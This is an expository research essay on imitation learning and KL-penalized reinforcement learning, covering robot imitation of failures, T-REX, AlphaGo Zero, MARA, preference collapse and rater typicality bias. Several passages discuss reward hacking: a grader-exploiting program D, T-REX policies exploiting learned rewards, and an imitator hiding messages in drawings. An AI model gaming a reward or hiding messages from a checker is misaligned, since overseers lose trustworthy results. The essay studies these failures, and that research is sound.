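Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person builds the stack in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can build the stack too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks nearly identical to the person's failures.

The designers want slow, successful stacks. Let $f$ be the share of trials in which the robot fails, and suppose it stacks slowly in the rest. Write $\rho$ for the person's behavior and $\pi$ for the robot's. The reverse KL divergence is

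$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=f\log\frac{f}{0.05}+(1-f)\log\frac{1-f}{0}.$$

The zero appears because the person never stacks slowly, and it makes the second term infinite unless the robot never stacks slowly either. At $f=1$ that term vanishes, leaving $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0 nats, so the robot that best mimics the person fails every time.

An ideal discriminator favors the same behavior. As explained earlier, it gives each outcome the score $\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, so a slow stack scores 0, while a failure scores about 0.05 even if the robot always fails.

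| How often the robot fails | Reverse KL divergence | Average discriminator reward | Discriminator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | infinite | 0 | 100% |
| 5% of trials | infinite | 0.025 | 97.5% |
| 50% of trials | infinite | 0.045 | 97.5% |
| always | 3.0 nats | 0.048 | 97.5% |

Christiano writes that a robot that always fails is as hard as possible to distinguish from the person. If difficulty means the share of wrong guesses, constant failure only ties for hardest, because a robot that fails 5% of the time fools the discriminator just as often (last column). The discriminator's graded score breaks the tie in favor of constant failure. So does the objective of *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). That objective is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. The divergence is 0.59 nats for a robot that always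 fails and 0.69 for one that always succeeds.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) explains that supervised training on demonstrations, known as behavior cloning, minimizes the forward KL divergence. This divergence is always infinite here because the robot can never produce the person's fast stacks. In practice, it is finite because a model gives every outcome at least a tiny probability. The model then gets its best score by putting the rest of its probability on failure, since slow stacks never appear in the data.

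The conclusion still holds if the person rarely stacks slowly, say once in a thousand trials. The robot then matches the person best by keeping the person's ratio between the two outcomes it can produce, 1 slow stack to 50 failures, so it would still fail 98% of the time. The result is the same under KL divergence in either direction, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the average discriminator reward.

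### What the argument assumes

The example only works if the robot is worse than the person at stacking but can reproduce the person's failures about as well. If the robot could stack quickly, imitating the person as closely as possible would mean succeeding 95% of the time. A model may also be limited by being too small or having too little data to learn what the person does.

The score also has to count the time taken. A discriminator given only the final pile would accept slow stacks, and the robot could match the person exactly by succeeding in 95% of trials, though it would still have to fail on purpose in the other 5%.

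Designers can therefore repair the score by leaving out differences that don't matter. Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* suggests matching only the averages of chosen features, or adding a score for those features to a score for overall resemblance. But it warns that the safety of this approach is unclear, because a system that does a task differently from humans may be acting dangerously. A discriminator can also miss important differences. In an example from Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an imitator produces convincing photos of cat drawings that contain hidden messages.

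In the block example, designers want a behavior the person never shows. Christiano concludes that imperfect imitation can't guarantee that a system will do only what a person would do, and that designers shouldn't want this guarantee anyway.

### Removing the failures

Training only on successful demonstrations would leave the robot no failures to copy, but would also give it no reason to stack slowly rather than fail, because the remaining demonstrations all show fast stacks. Slow stacking and failing both have infinite reverse KL divergence from those demonstrations, and an ideal discriminator gives both a score of 0.

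Sometimes there are no failures to remove. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) describes a game in which an agent chooses one of several doors. The first is worth 1 point but needs a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. The others need no code. One of them is worth 2 points, and each of the rest loses the agent 2. The 2-point door changes from game to game, and only the expert knows which it is.

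The expert opens the winning door every time, so every demonstration is a success. An imitator sees the expert choose each free door equally often and learns to pick one at random. With four doors, this loses two-thirds of a point on average. An agent without the expert's knowledge does best by entering the code, which the expert never does. In the experiment, imitation averaged −0.59 points and combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning reached −0.17, compared with a best possible average of 1.

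Weihs and colleagues achieved that average by deciding separately for each situation whether to imitate. They trained an extra part of the network only to predict the expert's actions. Where its predictions were close, the agent mostly imitated, and elsewhere it mostly learned from reward. This solves the problem only if a usable reward is available.

### Giving the demonstrator AI help

Christiano suggests that the system could imitate a person working with an AI assistant. For example, a person might direct one AI that performs basic movements, and another AI could learn from these demonstrations how to combine the movements. In the block example, the person could operate the robot by remote control. Successful demonstrations would then take 10 seconds, and the robot could copy them.

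This works when the person and the robot differ in their bodies. It helps less when the learner can't reproduce the person's judgment, and a person with capable assistants may be even harder to imitate. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano is nonetheless optimistic about imitation, arguing that demonstrators who use AI could take it far beyond unaided human ability. He leaves open whether it can make full use of an AI system's abilities. He sees efficiency as the main difficulty, because learning to imitate someone is often harder than achieving the goal in another way.

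### Meeting halfway

Another approach is to change how the person demonstrates the task. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano describes a game with three players. Hugh is a person, Arthur is an AI system learning the task, and Eva is an AI system that acts as the discriminator. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses which attempt is whose. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but Hugh must complete the task every time.

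In the block example, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds and take care not to fail. Arthur would then resemble him most by stacking the blocks slowly.

Hugh, the human player, needs to know which of his actions distinguish him from the AI. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates this with a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. Eva, who tries to tell the two players apart, may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The AI then wastes its time chasing stars and scores badly, even if it could match Hugh's score by other means. Hugh can fix this by no longer collecting stars, so that Eva has to find another difference.

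The method can teach Arthur any task within what Christiano calls the *intersection* of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. Suppose training gets stuck and Arthur still can't do the task. Hugh always completes it, so Eva can tell them apart. Eva's rule labels each successful way of doing the task either "Hugh" or "Arthur", and neither of them can find a way to succeed that earns the other's label. A task is within the intersection only if Eva can't learn such a rule.

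As a result, Arthur may end up weaker than either of them alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but Arthur can't move at all when limited to movements they share. The same problem can arise at any step of a longer task. Arthur also can't learn to do anything that Hugh can't do, even if it would have been easy to learn from a reward. Christiano proposes recovering the lost ability through repeated rounds in which Hugh gets help from AI systems, but is unsure how often this would work.

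*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) tests a related idea with an AI teacher in place of Hugh. The teacher has more information than its student. In the Corners task, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and must reach one of the four corners. The teacher knows which corner is the target, while the student has to search. In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a field of obstacles, and the student sees only the three cells in front of it. In CollectHealth, the agent has to collect the right type of object. The table gives the teacher's success rate followed by the student's.

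| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student clones a fully informed teacher | 100%, 24% | 100%, 12% | 100%, 28% |
| SITT: penalty on actions the student can't match | 93%, 37% | 95%, 74% | 93%, 49% |
| RAIL: teacher uses only shared information | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 98% |
| Student learns from reward, with no teacher | –, 100% | –, 100% | –, 78% |

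When Mammadov and colleagues gave students the same information as their teachers, cloning and the other imitation methods matched or came close to the teachers' performance. This is good evidence that the difference in information caused the failures.

SITT, an earlier method, pushes the teacher toward behavior that the student can copy. The students improved, but the teachers got worse. RAIL instead converts both agents' observations into a shared code that keeps only the information available to both, and trains the teacher to act on that code. In Corners, a network predicting the target from the teacher's code was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The teacher therefore had to learn to search, a policy the student could use.

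These results show that a teacher can adapt to a weaker learner and still complete the task. They don't show that it can do so without losing efficiency, because a success rate doesn't measure the extra steps spent searching. RAIL's teacher also learns from the task's reward, so the method still needs that reward.

### Learning the goal from ranked demonstrations

Christiano's fallback is to maximize a score for success, even when the aim is to imitate people. One option is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximize it. But most versions infer a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so if the demonstrator plays badly, the inferred reward favors bad play.

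Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoided this by asking which demonstrations were better. Their method, T-REX, starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of play, and $R_i$ is its total reward for a clip from demonstration $i$. Training adjusts the network so that

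$$P(j\text{ is better than }i)=\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

is high whenever demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximizes the learned reward. If the ranking reveals what makes play better, the policy can keep improving after it passes the best demonstration.

Brown and colleagues generated 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games, using copies of a game-playing agent saved at different stages of its training. They hid the on-screen score from the reward network so that it couldn't use the score to determine the reward. The table shows six of the games.

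| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behavior cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while cloning and GAIL never did. GAIL had better data, since Brown and colleagues trained it only on demonstrations from the best saved agent. Cloning only the best demonstrations worked no better than cloning all of them, probably because too little data remained.

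The Atari results make imitation look like a worse target than it is. Earlier work had found that methods like GAIL failed on these games even with nearly optimal demonstrations, so part of the problem is in training these methods. *Policy Contrastive Imitation Learning* later described adversarial imitation as hard to train and its discriminators as fragile.

Simulated robots provide a fairer test. With the weakest demonstrations for HalfCheetah, a running robot, the best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5, while T-REX reached 46.9 and GAIL reached 7.4. But on a hopping robot, GAIL beat the best demonstration at all three levels of demonstration quality and narrowly beat T-REX at one of them. An imperfect imitator can outperform its demonstrator, even though its objective doesn't reward doing so.

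T-REX's learned reward is itself a proxy, and it sometimes fails. In Pong, it rewarded long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, it predicted scores poorly outside the demonstrations, yet the policy trained on it learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. When paid workers ranked the demonstrations, they ordered 59% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. Using their rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

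Researchers had already used this kind of comparison to learn from human preferences in 2017, and RLHF now uses it to train chatbots.

### AlphaGo Zero and human games

The board game Go allows a more direct comparison, because a program can learn it from human games or by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did both in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They trained one neural network to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games. A second network with the same design, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games.

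Before each move in self-play, AlphaGo Zero simulates 1,600 continuations, guided by its network's estimates of which moves are promising and who is winning. This search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone. Training then makes the network's move probabilities $p(a)$ match the search's probabilities $s(a)$ by minimizing

$$-\sum_a s(a)\log p(a),$$

while also teaching the network to predict the winner. A stronger network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better moves to copy.

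After three days of training, the network trained on human games correctly predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0%. But AlphaGo Zero played much better, and had overtaken the human-trained player within the first 24 hours.

Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from moves that people hadn't considered. It rediscovered standard corner sequences, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. A score for resembling professional play would have penalized those variations.

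A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero didn't use, so this result is weaker evidence against human data.

AlphaGo Zero's network still learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which gets stronger during training. A new network took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current one. This check was reliable because the rules of Go determine the winner exactly, so the network had no flawed proxy to exploit.

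*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. None of these games requires cooperation, unlike Diplomacy, where self-play without human data did poorly.

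## How a KL penalty keeps rare correct answers rare

AlphaGo Zero's training had no penalty for departing from human games, whereas a KL penalty discourages a language model from departing from its reference policy. In the four-program example, the reference policy writes the ordinary correct program, A, 500 times as often as the novel correct program, C. The verifier gives both the same reward, but no penalty weight makes C more common relative to A.

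### The ratio between two answers

GX-Chen and colleagues show this by dividing one response's probability under the optimal policy by another's. The constant $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the odds are the same as under the reference policy. Lowering $\beta$ removes more of the wrong answers, but A is still 500 times as likely as C.

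GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small policy to choose among 100 answers, starting from equal probabilities so that at first it tried rare correct answers as often as common ones. The trained policy still never favored a correct answer that was improbable under the reference policy over an equally rewarded one that was probable, so poor exploration isn't the reason rare correct answers stay rare.

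Unequal rewards can greatly change the relative probabilities of answers, because the exponential magnifies small differences. Suppose two answers are equally common in the reference, one earns 0.1 more, and $\beta$ is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. With a penalty this weak, the better answer becomes $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as probable as the other, which practically disappears despite being almost as good.

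When the rarer answer has the higher reward, one value of $\beta$ makes the two equally probable:

$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

In one simulation, a common answer earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one earned 1. The formula predicted that the policy would start to prefer the rarer answer once $\beta$ fell below about 0.13, and the trained policies did switch between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. A and C earn the same reward, so the formula's numerator is zero and no positive $\beta$ makes them equally likely.

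### Why a forward KL penalty doesn't change the odds

Replacing reverse KL with forward KL doesn't improve C's odds against A. The forward penalty's optimum, $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, also multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends only on the response's reward, so the odds between responses with equal rewards don't change. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward of 1 for every program that passes, the forward penalty gives A 94.9% and C 0.19%, which is still 500 to 1. It also leaves the common bug, B, at 4.7%, whereas the reverse penalty nearly eliminates it.

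*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about *f-divergences*, a family that includes KL in both directions, chi-squared and Jensen-Shannon. With any penalty from this family, the optimal policy still has the reference probability as a factor.

Forward KL doesn't stop the exploit, D, either. At $\beta=0.1$ with the faulty grader, D still makes up 92.5% of the output, compared with 97.8% under reverse KL. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the forward penalty has no term for that response. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy can then put probability on it if its reward exceeds that of every response the reference policy gives. Under reverse KL, the penalty for doing so would be infinite.

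### Paying more for improbable good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues turn the condition for equal probabilities into a remedy. If C needs a higher reward to draw level with A, training can supply one. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a few steps to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. Sample a batch of responses and compute their rewards.
2. Mark as good every response whose reward is at least a threshold $\tau$.
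3. Choose as the anchor, $z$, the good response with the highest reference probability.
4. Replace the reward of every good response $y$ with
$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\bigl(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr).$$
5. Leave all other rewards unchanged and update the policy as usual.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Every good response ends up with the same probability.

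In the example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a threshold of 1, the anchor is A. C gets a bonus of $0.1\times\log 500$, or about 0.62, which raises its reward from 1 to 1.62 and makes it as probable as A. But D also passes the verifier and has the same reference probability as C, so it gets the same bonus and its probability also rises to a third.

| Program | KL penalty, exploit earns 1 | MARA, exploit earns 1 | KL penalty, exploit earns 2 | MARA, exploit earns 2 |
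|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary correct | 99.6% | 33.3% | 2.2% | 33.3% |
| B, ordinary wrong | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| C, novel correct | 0.2% | 33.3% | under 0.01% | 33.3% |
| D, exploit | 0.2% | 33.3% | 97.8% | 33.3% |
| Truly correct (A and C) | 99.8% | 66.7% | 2.2% | 66.7% |

When the exploit earns 1, the average proxy reward before the bonus is almost the same with and without MARA, but the share of truly correct programs falls by a third with MARA. The KL penalty had kept both C and D rare because the reference model rarely produced them. MARA removes the effect of reference probability, so both become more common, and keeping D rare depends on the verifier. If the verifier rejected D, A and C would each make up half of the programs under MARA, and every program would be correct.

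The last two columns show a case where MARA helps against an exploit. MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so the grader's extra point for D has no effect. This depends on the threshold the designer chooses. At $\tau=2$, only D would count as good, and it would take 97.8% again.

MARA also divides probability equally among individual responses rather than among ideas. If a hundred different versions of the exploit passed, each would get as large a share as A. In practice, the bonus applies only to responses that appear in a batch, so it can't bring back an answer the policy no longer produces.

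### MARA's results

In the clearest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave the same reward for either number in the correct format. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving a single answer in all but one run, usually 1, which the original model already favored. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give the two numbers about equally often, and it kept the correct format.

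A harder test used open-ended chat, where no verifier exists. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a reward model's scores, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. A different reward model scored these answers, and another measure estimated how many of the ten were meaningfully distinct. GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms that compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

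| Training method | Training reward | Separate reward model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward-KL version scored highest on the separate reward model and gave the most distinct answers, even though the proof that MARA equalizes good answers covers only reverse KL. The reverse-KL version gave more distinct answers than RLOO, but the difference is about the size of the standard error, 0.25. Semantic diversity, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, decreased with every method.

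GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA in drug design, with a model that writes molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein with other properties, including whether software could find a way to synthesize the molecule. Each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules. REINVENT, a standard drug design algorithm, found an average of 6,569 distinct molecules with a reward of at least 0.80, and adding MARA raised this to 6,834. At a cutoff of 0.85, the averages were 1,614 without MARA and 1,796 with it, but the standard deviation across runs of REINVENT alone was 407.

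On a second task, which allowed only one type of chemical reaction, MARA raised the number of molecules scoring above 0.85 from 1,098 to 1,235. But changing one REINVENT parameter gave 1,488 without MARA, more than MARA reached at any value tried. MARA also did not consistently make the molecules more structurally diverse. Its effect was modest on these molecule tasks, where rewards varied and the number of possible answers was huge, compared with its large effect when two answers had exactly equal rewards.

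### Preference collapse

Many questions have no correct answer, and for these the designer may want a model's answers to reflect how opinion is divided. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples and 30% prefer oranges. Xiao and colleagues want the model to choose apples 70% of the time. They show that a KL penalty prevents this even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

Their argument uses the standard formula for learning rewards from comparisons, under which a 70% preference means that apples earn $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, more than oranges. With $\beta=1$, the ratio result becomes

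$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{apples})}{\pi^*(\text{oranges})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{apples})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{oranges})}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}.$$

If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the trained policy says apples 70% of the time, as intended. If the reference says apples 80% of the time, the trained policy says it 90% of the time. If the reference says apples only 10% of the time, the trained policy says it 21% of the time, so it usually gives the answer that only a minority prefers. As the reference policy's probability of giving one answer approaches 100%, so does the trained policy's, and the other answer disappears. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*.

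Lowering $\beta$ reduces the reference's influence but exaggerates the majority preference. At $\beta=0.1$, with a reference that gives both answers equal probability, the odds of apples become $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, and the policy outputs apples 99.98% of the time. The policy produces the correct split only if $\beta=1$ and the reference gives both answers equal probability.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two language models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Length is one likely reason, because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. A longer response can therefore be far less probable without being worse.

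One remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, $-\log\pi(y)$. The optimum is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which doesn't depend on the reference probability. This bonus alone can make a language model write nonsense, so the practical version applies it only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. The divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller model and from 2.23 to 1.57 on the larger one. The larger model's responses also grew from an average length of 108 to 254, and their *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 4.8 to 5.6.

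This version protects minority opinions that the reference policy already produces fairly often, but it doesn't help novel answers. In the four-program example with $\beta=1$, any threshold between 0.001 and 0.5 removes the reference's influence on A but not on C, so A would outnumber C by 1,000 to 1 instead of 500 to 1.

All these figures assume a perfect reward. If raters also prefer familiar answers, their bias adds to the reference policy's.

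### Is the reward to blame?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues instead that maximizing the average reward drives a policy toward one answer, and that a KL penalty only resists this.

The argument concerns the path that training takes. Each answer contributes to the average reward in proportion to its current probability, so common answers get larger updates. Let $a(y)$ be the *advantage* of a response, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. If training follows the exact gradient without a penalty, the odds between A and C change at the rate

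$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(C)}=\pi(A)\,a(A)-\pi(C)\,a(C).$$

A and C have equal advantages, but A is 500 times as probable, so its probability grows faster. Following this equation until 99% of programs pass leaves C at about 0.02%, a fifth of its starting share. The optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ has C at 0.2%, so by this comparison the penalty protects the novel program.

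In one experiment that supports the diagnosis, an agent moved through a grid toward either of two destinations with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Trained using GRPO with a bonus for varied behavior, the agent found both destinations early on but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with more paths. The experiment didn't use a pretrained model, so bias inherited from one can't explain the result.

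Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable even with equal rewards. If every possible answer earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would not change under their equation. The probabilities of A and C diverge because the policy is also learning to avoid B. Their equation also omits the KL penalty, which changes both the optimal policy and the path training takes toward it.

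An analysis by Dymetman helps reconcile the two accounts. As $\beta$ approaches zero with a pass-or-fail verifier, the optimal policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy with all failing responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Training may never reach the filtered model, because a neural network can memorize one correct response much more easily than it can reproduce the right proportions across all of them. When $\beta$ is small, the objective favors the policy with the highest pass rate, even if that policy has lost most of its variety.

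Dymetman demonstrated this with 27 three-symbol sequences, 9 of them correct. The model chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so it couldn't represent the filtered model exactly. At $\beta=0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on three correct sequences, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on just one. A more flexible model that could represent the filtered model also collapsed at small $\beta$. Starting it from a policy trained with a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse.

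The experiment with 1 and 2 fits this account. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the ratio result predicts that their odds will stay the same as in the original model. Instead, nearly every run settled on one number, and in a few runs that number was 2, the less common one. The KL penalty explains why C stays rare even if training works perfectly, while the pursuit of reward helps explain why training often makes C even rarer. A larger $\beta$ can limit that further decline but can't improve C's odds against A.

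*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the conflicting claim that KL penalties prevent mode collapse, but its proof shows only that every answer keeps a probability above zero if the reference gives it one. C meets that condition at 0.2%, and would still meet it at one in a billion.

### Dividing the reward by popularity

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each answer's reward by the probability that the policy currently gives that answer. This cancels the advantage of common answers, so the policy settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the four-program example without a KL penalty, A, C and D would each get a third of the probability, as with MARA. Like MARA, the method favors whatever the verifier accepts. With the faulty grader, D would get half of the probability, and A and C a quarter each.

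In practice, the method estimates an answer's popularity from a small group of samples. Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known set of valid solutions, and measured how many of those solutions the trained model could find. All the methods tested used a KL penalty toward the original model.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
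| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a top-down view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large and came without removing the penalty, but they depend on the settings. On the causal task, groups of 16 samples gave 43.9%, while groups of 32 gave between 26% and 35%, depending on how the method limited very large rewards. The method also has to recognize when two responses count as the same answer, which is easier for graphs than for essays.

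In drug design, it also increased the number of molecules scoring above 0.85 from 418 to 1,580 on the first of MARA's two tasks. Plain REINVENT had found 1,614 on that task in the MARA experiments, so the two sets of results aren't comparable and don't show which remedy is better.

### Evidence on other divergences

Several teams still blame reverse KL specifically. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) replaced it with forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed on samples from the original model. On mathematics and database queries, this improved both accuracy on one attempt and the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, and the models forgot less of what they could do before. The 2025 preprint reports tests on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and finds that standard training often leaves a model less likely than the original to get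 at least one of several attempts right.

These results don't contradict the ratio result. Continued practice on the original model's answers can prevent the extra loss that Dymetman describes, in which training discards those answers, without making C any more common relative to A. The comparison between divergences is also not clear-cut, because GX-Chen and colleagues note that some GRPO implementations may have accidentally estimated the forward KL instead of the intended reverse KL.

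Forward KL can also be the whole objective instead of a penalty on a reward. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains a policy to match the filtered model, using divergences that range from forward to reverse KL. Closer to forward KL, the policy keeps more of the reference policy's variety but makes more mistakes. Even a perfect match would leave C at 0.2%, because the filtered model preserves the reference policy's relative odds among the answers that pass the filter.

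Helping C requires a different target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* builds one from groups of sampled responses, weighting each response in proportion to its reward, and approximates forward KL to that target. Responses with equal reward in a group then get equal weight, regardless of how likely they are under the reference policy.

*SAGE* keeps the KL penalty, on the grounds that removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, but changes the reference. When the model is uncertain between several lines of reasoning, the altered reference slightly favors the less common ones. This uses information that the reference probability of a complete answer doesn't contain, but an uncommon line of reasoning can still lead to an exploit rather than a discovery.

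## When raters reward the familiar

Even without a KL penalty, a reward can favor common answers. Developers can't grade a joke or an essay with a unit test, so they train a reward model on people's ratings, and people may rate a familiar answer above an equally good unfamiliar one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this tendency *typicality bias* and argue that it is a major reason chatbots give such similar answers.

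Psychological research gives reason to expect such a bias. Zhang and colleagues cite the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have encountered often, and studies of processing fluency, in which people judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

### Measuring the bias

Zhang and colleagues write the reward that raters produce as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\epsilon,$$

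where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a base model, trained only to predict text, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two responses. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more typical of two equally good responses earns more. The middle term is the anomaly score $-\log p(y)$ multiplied by $-\alpha$, so biased raters in effect add an anomaly penalty to the reward.

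To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 people rate responses from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness, and also for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues treated correctness as the true reward and helpfulness as the reward that raters give. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then tested whether raters found the more probable response more helpful. Their model was

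$$P(i\text{ is rated more helpful than }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\ell_i-\ell_j)}},$$

where $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token under the base model.

The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving the likelihood difference from one standard deviation below average to one above raised a response's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49 for $\alpha$.

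### The sharpening exponent

The effect on training follows from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Substituting the biased reward turns the bias term into a power of the reference probability, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The result is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

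Training raises the reference odds between two equally good answers to the power $\gamma$. Without the bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and the reference policy produces one twice as often as the other. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7, and the odds become $2^{6.7}$, or about 104 to 1. A heavier penalty weakens the sharpening. At $\beta=1$ the odds are about 3 to 1, but no value of $\beta$ brings them below 2 to 1.

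The figure of 104 to 1 illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict what training would do. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole response, while Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for responses of $n$ tokens is $1+\alpha/(\beta n)$. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, the odds are then only 2.4 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$, and 14 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$. The effect has the same direction, but its size depends heavily on response length and the penalty weight.

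The four programs show how a strong bias would affect a ranking. The table uses the same faulty grader, which gives the exploit a reward of 2, and adds a typicality bias of 0.57 applied to whole programs.

| Program | Reference policy | Reward without bias | Reward with bias | Optimal policy with bias, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary correct | 50.0% | 1 | 0.60 | over 99.99% |
| B, ordinary wrong | 49.8% | 0 | −0.40 | under 0.01% |
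| C, novel correct | 0.1% | 1 | −2.94 | almost zero |
| D, exploit | 0.1% | 2 | −1.94 | almost zero |

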